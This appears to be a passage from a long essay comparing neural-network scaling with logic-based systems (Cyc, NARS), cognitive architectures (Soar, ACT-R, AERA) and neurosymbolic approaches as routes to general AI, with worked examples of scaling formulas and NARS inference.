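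Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 6.9 equally likely tokens. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81, which corresponds to 6.1 tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much computation. It halves the part of the loss above the 1.69 floor, and halving that part again would take roughly another hundredfold increase.

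The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same computation and beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scaling laws from 2020 had favoured larger models trained on less text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that those laws relied on measurements from early in training, before the models had finished improving.

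The formula is now mostly of historical interest because Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only if training is the only expense. A smaller model trained on more tokens costs less to run, and according to Patel and Han, leading models now use up to 100 times that ratio.

The constants have not proved reliable either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper's charts and estimated the floor at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. If that is right, no model of any size could reach the loss of 1.81 that the original formula predicts for a tenfold increase. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to training runs that used less computation and tested it on runs that used more. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. The evidence is stronger for the general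 pattern, that loss falls steadily but ever more slowly as computation grows, than for any particular set of constants.

### Why a predictable loss does not make ability predictable

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. Success at a task can also change very unevenly as the error falls. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the problem 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. If a chart shows only final answers, steady improvement in the steps can look like a sudden new ability.

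Some abilities do not appear at all in weaker models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) concludes that one cannot predict every ability of a lower-loss model by extrapolating from higher-loss models. A developer may therefore know roughly how well the next model will predict text without knowing what it will be able to do.

Training after the prediction stage (pretraining) weakens the connection further. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer compared several OpenAI models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table shows the figures that *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from that comparison. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, so those losses can't be compared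 with Chinchilla's.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both reasoning models, o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound.

Loss and measures of ability have also improved at different speeds. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of ability did not show a matching speedup, and that researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly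 an artefact of measurement.

### What developers added to pretraining

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

The main method was **reinforcement learning** on tasks that a program can check. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Training makes the tokens in each correct attempt more likely, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and the tokens in each wrong attempt somewhat less likely, because it scored 0.25 below. Over many problems, this makes the model more likely to do things that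 lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation.

If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The 50 switches posed a similar difficulty, since a closer guess earned no better result. Pretraining therefore has to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes before this method can help. The method also suits mathematics and programming better than fields like business strategy, where nobody can check an answer quickly.

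Developers also let models use **more computation at answer time**, by writing a longer chain of reasoning or making several attempts. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. Without a checker that can recognise a correct answer, someone still has to pick it out of the 22.

The returns from longer reasoning diminish quickly. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published charts showing accuracy in a mathematics competition rising steadily with computation. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times more computation than the one before. If ten times the computation adds 15 percentage points, the next 15 require a hundred times the original amount.

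Another addition was **tool use**. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a short program, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text.

These additions seem to have sped up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the research group's own index of ability grew almost twice as fast in the two years after around April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Both still use computation to improve performance, as Sutton recommended, but in different ways from those described by the original scaling laws.

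### Results up to December 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions from many disciplines, designed to be hard for AI. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the difference comes from tools, which only the newer model had, but no route to AGI other than neural networks has a comparable result on such a broad exam.

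Exams consist of short questions, so the research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays programmers to do software tasks, records how long they take, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this length was about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about three hours for GPT-5 (2025), a 5,400-fold increase. As of December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. However, a 50% success rate is low for anyone who needs dependable work, and Wang's warning about the word "can" applies here.

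Progress varies by subject. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall on its index, at 166, and led in mathematics but not in software engineering. In mathematics, AI systems have gone beyond exams and proved results that had been open for decades.

Costs have fallen too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, perhaps because companies can charge extra until competitors catch up.

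Buyers' bills have not necessarily fallen. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the market prices of thousands of models for quality and found a much slower fall, of roughly half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Both findings can be true, because a customer with a fixed task can keep switching to cheaper models that do it equally well, while one who always buys the newest reasoning model pays for its longer answers. Neither figure includes the wages of people who check the output.

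Some of the fall in cost comes from training methods that need less computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025, and cites an older estimate of 3 times for 2012 to 2023. The older estimate covers only pretraining. The highest estimates include later training and come from models that reached a known level of ability with less computation than any earlier model.

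Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. The importance of algorithms makes it hard to defend the simplest scaling argument, that companies only need to buy more chips. It also supports Brooks, since much of the progress came from better ideas. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

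### The objection that neural networks need too much data and computation

Brooks complained that networks needed billions of examples where a person might need a handful, and the gap is still very large. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 10,000 times as many, and newer models train on more.

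The difference in energy is similar in size. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws one kilowatt, cooling included. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 70 million kilowatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts, the figure Brooks uses, needs about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years. By this rough estimate, training the model takes 20,000 times as much energy.

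Unlike a trained brain, however, a trained network can be copied. Shared between 100 million users, those 70 million kilowatt-hours come to 0.7 per user, not counting the energy used to answer their questions. A user who wants an LLM to sort letters into a company's own categories can often just put a few examples in the prompt, because pretraining has already supplied the general knowledge. The high cost of training therefore falls mostly on the few companies that train the largest models. Brooks was right that the cost would put such training out of reach of individuals and even large university departments.

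The objection is strongest where existing models know little and data are hard to get, as with a newly designed machine that has broken down only four times. A shortage of data may also limit further progress. Patel and Han point out that the supply of human text on the Internet is not growing fast enough to train ever larger models, and that filtering a fixed collection can improve it only to a limited extent. Developers already train on text written by models, but Patel and Han did not test how far this can replace new human text.

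### The hardware lottery

Another objection is that the results of neural networks, even if accepted, may not prove that the alternatives are worse. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Hardware at first held neural networks back and later favored them. Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s, but training large networks on ordinary processors was too slow. Graphics chips, made for video games, turned out to suit this training very well. Hooker recounts that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to detect cats, and that a year later other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

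Neural networks run well on graphics chips because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, and a chip can do thousands of the multiplications at once because none depends on another's result. To decide whether an invoice needs a signature, a logic-based system has to find the relevant statements in memory, and each search depends on what the last one found, so most of a graphics chip would sit idle. Brooks warned in 2019 that special chips for neural networks would tie the field to one kind of solution, and companies have since spent enormous sums on such chips.

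Symbolic methods have also had specialized hardware. In the 1980s, companies sold computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and Japan's government spent ten years developing parallel machines for logic programming. Cheaper general-purpose computers overtook both. But the budgets were tiny by today's standards, and none of those machines had modern amounts of data or memory, so the alternatives to neural networks have had a chance, but not an equal one.

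Small trials can't easily make up for this. The LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, was the standard for language before the transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which switching from the LSTM to the transformer was worth about 6 times more computation at 10¹⁵ operations, and about 28 times more at 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolate to 91 times at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. Anyone who had compared the two only at the smallest scale would have greatly underestimated the transformer.

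A rival route could have the same hidden advantage, or its early promise could disappear as it grows. A fairer test would run each approach at several budgets and compare how fast it improves, which costs far less than building each at full size. Researchers have published such curves for neural networks over a very wide range of computation. They have published far fewer for rival approaches, partly because those approaches have lacked money and suitable hardware, and partly because many of them depend on human work that more chips would not speed up.

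The results therefore show that neural networks, together with their tools, can reach a high level of general ability, which many researchers doubted as late as 2020. They also show that investing money and effort in neural networks improves this ability at a useful rate. They do not show that logic-based systems or cognitive architectures would have done worse with the same investment, because nobody has invested as much in them.

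How much this matters depends on who is choosing. A company that needs a working system next year benefits from the existing chips, software and trained models, whether or not the competition that produced them was fair. A public funder planning for the next fifteen years has more reason to pay for tests of the alternatives, since commercial investment already goes overwhelmingly to neural networks.

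## The case for logic-based systems and cognitive architectures

Logic-based systems and most cognitive architectures rely on knowledge that people can read. Suppose a company that requires a signature on invoices above 1,000 euros raises the limit to 2,000. In a logic-based system, someone edits one statement, and every later conclusion about invoices uses the new limit. If an answer is wrong, someone can trace the statements behind it and correct the faulty one. A neural network has no single weight that stores the limit, so its developers have to retrain it or supply the new limit with each question.

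A logic-based system can also combine a few explicit statements to derive many others. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, ask how a computer could work out that Mickey Mouse and Bullwinkle the Moose are not the same individual. It could do so if it knew that no mouse is a moose, but the 10,000 most common kinds of living things form about 50 million pairs, too many to list by hand. A biological family tree and one rule cover them all: unless one kind is a subtype of the other, assume that nothing belongs to both.

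### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned this approach into a general theory of intelligence. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions made of symbols and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, "invoice 52" designates a real invoice if the system can use the expression to pay it. An expression can also designate a process, such as requesting a signature, and the system interprets the expression by carrying out the process.

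Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon regarded this as an empirical claim that could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors could learn what kind of cause to look for but not which germ caused a particular disease.

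The success of LLMs does not refute the hypothesis. The claim of sufficiency, like the equivalence results, is that a suitable organisation exists, and it includes no method for finding one. The claim of necessity would be false if a generally intelligent network had nothing that works as a symbol. But current LLMs write and revise expressions and use tools to run programs they have written, which comes close to Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system. LLMs are stronger evidence against the further idea that people should write the symbols and rules themselves. Cyc was the largest test of that idea.

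### Cyc and the cost of writing down common sense

Early programs with hand-written rules were **brittle**, meaning that they worked on the cases their programmers had foreseen and failed badly on cases that were only slightly different. If invoices over 1,000 euros need a signature, a program that checks only whether the number exceeds 1,000 will also ask for one on an invoice for 50,000 yen, which is worth much less. A programmer can add a rule about currencies, but the program may then fail on a duplicate or a refund. A clerk handles all of these with general knowledge that nobody wrote into the program. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), the computer scientist Doug Lenat recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every subfield of AI was hitting "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense.

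In 1984, Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat." The staff found many such statements by looking for what writers leave unsaid. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", every reader knows that the wet head is the horse's. So the staff would enter that barns don't have heads and horses do, then generalise the second statement to animals.

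Cyc treats most statements as true by default, so they can have exceptions. It also assigns each statement to a context, which lets it list several Jedi in *Star Wars* and record that none exist in the real world, without a contradiction. When arguments conflict, it collects those for and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them, such as preferring the more specific argument.

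Lenat expected that about a million hand-entered statements would give Cyc enough background to learn much of the rest by reading, starting in the mid-1990s. By 1995, the team had entered about a million statements and spent 100 person-years. Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* puts the eventual totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, the first million statements took about 12 minutes each and the later ones about 8. These figures are rough because they include programming and other work. Still, the time per statement fell by only about a third in nearly 30 years, and it would have fallen much further if Cyc had learned to read well enough to take over.

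Speed was another problem. Cyc's language can express things like "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", but general reasoning in such a rich language is extremely slow. The team therefore wrote specialised reasoners for common problems. One stores every conclusion of the form "A is in B and B is in C, so A is in C" in advance, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat admitted that the general theorem prover, intended as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off. Although Cyc could in principle reason about anything, in practice it depended on people noticing which problems were too slow and writing faster methods for them.

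Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its developers considered it ready for wider use. A project with the Cleveland Clinic started with statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each link. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early osteoporosis. If it was correct, patients would also have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could look up in their records. This is a good use of explicit reasoning, because a doctor can check every step. But Lenat and Marcus do not report how many of Cyc's explanations proved correct.

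Liu considers Cyc a failure and finds no evidence that it has general intelligence. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calls it neither a success nor a failure and points out that very few AI companies have lasted 40 years. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other researchers because it was a closed system. Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to measure what all those statements had achieved.

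Lenat wrongly claimed in 1995 that a computer could not use statistics to work out who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Networks trained to predict text have since learned to handle most such sentences, without anyone entering facts about police or demonstrations. Cyc is therefore strong evidence against entering common sense by hand, but weaker evidence against logic, because a logic-based system could gather its own knowledge instead.

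### NARS, a logic for a system that never knows enough

Pei Wang designed NARS to do that. It follows what he calls the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, which has three parts. The system has a fixed capacity for processing. It has to work in real time, meaning that a new task may arrive at any moment and may need an answer soon. It must also accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. Wang thinks intelligence is the ability to adapt under these conditions.

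This rules out axioms, because new evidence might overturn any belief. It also rules out a guarantee of the best answer, because the system may have to reply before it has considered everything it knows. NARS instead attaches to each belief two numbers that measure the evidence for it. The simplest beliefs have the form S → P, meaning "S is a kind of P". If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ the favourable part, then

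frequency f = w⁺/w and confidence c = w/(w + k),

where k is a positive constant. Wang, in *NARS*, sets k to 1.

Suppose NARS is learning whether parcels from a courier called Swift arrive on time. One depot has recorded ten Swift parcels, eight of them on time, and another has recorded four, one of them on time. The **revision** rule combines evidence from separate sources by adding up the cases.

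| Evidence | On time (w⁺) | All parcels (w) | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First depot | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Second depot | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Both | 9 | 14 | 0.64 | 14/15 = 0.93 |

The combined frequency is closer to the first depot's because that depot has more evidence. Confidence rises even though the depots disagree, because it measures only the amount of evidence. When k = 1, confidence also shows how much the next case could change the frequency. After the first depot's ten parcels, one more would make the frequency either 8/11 or 9/11. These differ by 1/11, or about 0.09, which equals 1 − c.

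Properties also count as evidence. Each known property of fish is evidence for "whales are fish" if whales share it and evidence against if they do not.

Other rules derive new beliefs from two beliefs that share a term. In the table, the first premise has the values f₁ and c₁ and the second has f₂ and c₂.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Evidence for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M → P, S → M | S → P | f = f₁f₂, c = f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
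| Induction | M → P, M → S | S → P | w⁺ = f₁f₂c₁c₂, w = f₂c₁c₂ |
| Abduction | P → M, S → M | S → P | w⁺ = f₁f₂c₁c₂, w = f₁c₁c₂ |

**Deduction** applies a general belief to a case. Suppose NARS has the combined belief about Swift and is told, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.90, that parcel 52 is a Swift parcel. It concludes that parcel 52 will be on time, with frequency 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 and confidence 0.64 × 1 × 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.54. This confidence is equivalent to 1.2 direct observations. Confidence falls with each further deduction, so a conclusion that depends on ten premises, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.90, has a confidence of only 0.35.

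**Induction** generalises from a case. If parcel 52 is a Swift parcel and arrives damaged, NARS derives that Swift parcels arrive damaged. With both premises at frequency 1 and confidence 0.90, w is 0.81, so the conclusion's confidence is 0.81/1.81 = 0.45. **Abduction** infers an explanation. If wet parcels arrive damaged and parcel 52 is damaged, NARS derives that parcel 52 got wet, again with a confidence of 0.45. Each inductive or abductive step provides at most one case's worth of evidence, so the conclusion's confidence cannot exceed 0.5 until revision adds more.

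Induction and abduction are invalid in traditional logic because they can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, replies that a truth value in NARS summarises past experience and does not guarantee future results. This makes the rules consistent, but only tests can show whether they lead to good predictions.

Contradictions are much less dangerous to NARS than to classical logic, in which a single contradiction lets a system prove anything. In one of Wang's examples, NARS has deduced that Tweety is an animal from the facts that Tweety is a robin, robins are birds and birds are animals. It then receives a statement from another source, with confidence 0.90, that Tweety is not an animal. Revision lowers the frequency of "Tweety is an animal" from 1 to 0.23. Further inference slightly weakens the original facts, so that the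 frequency of "Tweety is a robin" falls from 1 to 0.93. Wang therefore describes reasoning and learning as the same process in NARS, because each step is an inference and its lasting effect on memory is learning.

Lenat had dropped numerical certainties from Cyc because its staff would have had to make them up. NARS can calculate its numbers from evidence, but only if it has observed the cases itself. In the Tweety example, Wang assigns every fact a confidence of 0.90, equivalent to nine favourable cases, rather than calculating it from observations. The exact formulas may matter less than they seem to. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) reports that PLN, a rival logic based on probability theory, often gives a similar value for strength (its counterpart to NARS's frequency) times confidence when the underlying probabilities are very uncertain.

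### How NARS divides its attention

A system with 1,000 beliefs has about 500,000 pairs of beliefs, and one with a million has about 500 billion. Only pairs that share a term can be premises, but that still leaves far too many to try. Wang's *From NARS to a Thinking Machine* explains how NARS chooses among them. Its memory is a network of concepts, such as "Swift parcel", each holding the beliefs and tasks about one term. Every concept, belief and task has a priority.

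In each working cycle, NARS picks a concept at random, favoring those with higher priority, and then picks a task and a belief from that concept in the same way. It applies the rules that fit the pair, stores the results and adjusts the priorities. Items gain priority if they have been useful before or are relevant to the current situation. When memory is full, NARS deletes the items with the lowest priority.

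NARS therefore has no fixed procedure for answering a question about parcel 52. It may report the best answer it has found so far and later replace it with a better one. It may also answer the same question differently on another day, because its beliefs and priorities have changed. Wang considers this normal for an intelligent system, but it would be a drawback in payroll software.

### Soar, ACT-R and AERA

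Cognitive architectures start from a design for the whole mind. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar in the early 1980s. It keeps a description of the current situation in a working memory and its skills in if-then rules. Suppose a robot running Soar stands in a corridor with two doors and has to reach the kitchen. One decision cycle goes as follows:

1. Soar adds what the robot's sensors report to working memory.
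2. All rules that match the situation fire together. Some propose actions, here "take the left door" and "take the right door", and others may express a preference between them.
3. Soar selects one action based on the preferences.
4. Further rules carry out the action, by changing working memory or sending commands to the motors.

If no rule prefers either door, Soar reaches an impasse and sets up a smaller problem, deciding between the doors. It might simulate going through each one and find on its map that the left door leads to the kitchen. Soar then stores a new rule that prefers the left door in this situation, a form of learning called chunking. Next time, the robot chooses the left door without having to work through the choice again.

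ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, has a similar cycle but fires only one rule at a time. Its main purpose is to model people, including their speed and mistakes. For example, a memory becomes easier to retrieve with use and harder with time. If someone has used one fact once and another four times, all about equally long ago, ACT-R's standard equations predict that they will recall the second about four times as fast, other things being equal. Psychologists can test this by timing people's recall. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, contrasts ACT-R's emphasis on modelling people accurately with Soar's emphasis on covering many kinds of behaviour.

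AERA, by Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues, starts with a small amount of hand-written knowledge and builds many small models of what causes what. It keeps the models whose predictions come true and deletes those that keep failing. In its best-known demonstration, AERA watched people act out television interviews for about 20 hours and then played the interviewer or guest itself. That is very little data by the standards of neural networks, but the interviews covered a narrow subject in a simplified setting.

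### What these systems have demonstrated

Soar probably has the most impressive large-scale demonstration. In a 1997 military exercise, a Soar program called TacAir-Soar flew 722 simulated missions in 48 hours. Its developers had written its more than 5,000 rules with the help of experts, so the exercise showed that Soar can run a large body of knowledge, but not that it can acquire one. Cognitive architectures have also done well as theories of the mind. Rosenbloom reports that a design based on features shared by Soar, ACT-R and similar architectures predicted the connections between brain regions better than standard neuroscience models did.

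The evidence for NARS is weaker. Wang lists applications to medical diagnosis (2011), decisions about heart procedures (2015), detecting unusual events in a city (2020, with Cisco), and collision warnings for drivers (2022, with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory). The last two combined NARS with other techniques, including deep learning in the Cisco project, so their results would not show what NARS can do alone. Wang's own overview describes the working examples as proofs of concept that cover only simple cases.

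Research on NARS has continued. Wang published a second edition of his book on its logic in 2025. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a programming language for NARS agents that covers eight of the logic's nine levels, from simple "is a kind of" statements to plans and goals, but not the ninth, in which the system monitors itself. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) reconsiders how the logic should handle goals.

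*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) provides reasoning problems in English with translations into Narsese, the formal language of NARS. It includes only translations that produced the right answer when run in a practical version of NARS. This filtering makes the translations reliable, but it also removes the cases NARS got wrong, so the benchmark can't show how often NARS makes mistakes.

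### The problem of breadth

No logic-based system or cognitive architecture comes close to LLMs in breadth. Rosenbloom, who helped develop the cognitive architecture Soar, writes that any single LLM system has a "huge power advantage" over any single cognitive one, where power means the range of problems a system can handle. In his view, cognitive architectures have more of the mechanisms a mind needs, such as learning during use and reflecting on their own reasoning, but too little knowledge to apply them widely. Reasoning models have since reduced the advantage in reflection. Rosenbloom also says that researchers have had essentially no success in developing useful benchmarks for cognitive architectures, so it is hard to tell how fast these systems are improving.

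Wang replies that he never aimed for the breadth of human skill. In 2006 he wrote that a system's intelligence depends on what it can learn to do, not on what it can already do, and in 2021 he added that focusing on solving problems confuses intelligence with skill. By this standard, a newly started NARS that can do nothing useful might still be more intelligent than a program that plays perfect chess. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson likewise argue that builders of AGI should copy a feature of the human mind only if there is a reason for every intelligent system to have it.

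The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The ability to learn should eventually produce skills, and NARS had reached version 3.0 when Wang described it in his doctoral dissertation in 1995. Its supporters can fairly say that few people have worked on it and that nobody has given it anything like the experience or computation that LLMs receive, but they still need to show that it would make good use of that experience and computation.

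A test of Wang's view could use invented games or machines whose rules are new to both NARS and an LLM. Both systems would get the same observations, some of them misleading, and the same limits on memory and computation, and would have to answer questions at unpredictable times. The results would support Wang's view if NARS matched the LLM's accuracy after fewer observations in many such domains, without anyone writing new code for each. NARS would also have to keep this advantage as the number of facts grew from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, because choosing which beliefs to combine would get much harder, and simple examples can't show whether its way of setting priorities would still work. NARS would fail by Wang's own standard if it needed help from its programmers in every new domain or stopped improving as its experience grew.

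## The case for combining neural networks with symbolic methods

Neurosymbolic systems divide work between neural networks and symbolic programs. For example, a neural network can read the amounts on a smudged, handwritten invoice, which nobody has managed to write good rules for. A short program can then add them up and get the same total every time, while a network that learned addition from examples may make mistakes. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, traces the idea partly to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described nerve cells as units that compute logic.

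The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for such combinations for some thirty years. In the 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes neural networks as good at learning but weak at generalising, and symbolic systems as the reverse. A general system would therefore need three things from the symbolic tradition:

- Variables. Anyone who understands y = 3x + 2 can work out y for any x, including numbers they have never met.
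- Structured expressions. "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" use the same words, and only the structure shows who is on top.
- Records of individuals. A database can store facts about one person separately from facts about people in general. Marcus warned in 2001 that networks without such records would overgeneralise, and counts the false statements that LLMs invent as an example.

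Using symbolic methods does not require giving up neural networks. Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) distinguishes networks that manipulate symbols internally, networks that do not, and hybrids that combine networks with symbol manipulation. Most researchers had worked on networks that do not manipulate symbols, which Marcus attributed to sociology rather than logic. For example, Geoffrey Hinton compared symbols in 2015 to the luminiferous aether, the substance that physicists once wrongly believed carried light. In 2018 he likened hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car.

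*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that neurosymbolic approaches are the most promising path to systems that both recognise patterns and reason robustly, particularly where users need structured knowledge, explanations and trustworthy answers.

### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

Marcus's view had wide support among researchers. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed the field and received 475 responses, two thirds from academics and about a fifth from students. The panel asked for the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. The other 38.2% chose 25% or less.

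Only slightly more than 55% of the respondents, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, so the majority consists of roughly 160 people. Those who care about reasoning were probably more likely to answer. The meaning of 50% is also unclear, because a system could do nearly all its arithmetic in a neural network and still depend completely on a small proof checker.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in Nature, reported that the vast majority of members did not think neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. But the percentages above are only about reasoning, and the 38.2% includes anyone who answered zero. In a separate question, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those approaches already included systems with symbolic parts.

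AAAI published the survey in March 2025, before any of the mathematical results of 2026. It is good evidence of what researchers expected then, but not of what networks can do now.

### Four ways to combine them

One way to combine the two is to build logic into a network's training. Gradient descent needs quantities that change gradually, but in ordinary logic a statement is either true or false. Logic tensor networks therefore give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A common formula for the truth of "if A, then B" is 1 − A + AB.

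Suppose a network given a photograph outputs 0.9 for "penguin" but 0.2 for "bird". The rule "if it is a penguin, it is a bird" then has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28. If training penalises truth values below 1, gradient descent will raise the output for "bird" and lower the one for "penguin". The rule helps even with unlabelled photographs. But it doesn't identify which output was wrong, and somebody has to write such rules for every subject.

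A network can also learn the logic itself. In *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, Chen (2025) built a network in which each unit takes two inputs and learns which of the 16 possible logical operations, such as "and" or "or", to apply to them. On a set of census data, it classified 84.8% of people correctly and took up 640 bytes, while an ordinary network classified 84.9% correctly and took up 15 kilobytes. However, it had none of an LLM's general knowledge, and Chen found that such networks become harder to interpret as they grow.

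A second way to combine the two is to have an LLM translate the problem for a separate solver. Chen tested this on questions like "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?" One LLM wrote down relevant facts, such as when each man lived. Another translated them into a logical language, and a solver deduced the answer. If the facts and the translation are right, the answer must be right too.

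The translation was often wrong. At first, 17.8% of questions got no answer, mostly because the solver could not read its input. Chen then added a program that stopped the LLM from writing anything ungrammatical, and the share of unanswered questions fell to 1.5%. The system still answered only 54.5% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 60.6% for the same small LLM reasoning in plain English. Chen traced the loss to translations that were grammatical but wrong. For instance, one fact might mention "1519" and another "16th century", which the solver could not compare. The LLMs were small and are now old, so newer ones would translate better, but a solver still cannot detect when a grammatical translation misstates the problem.

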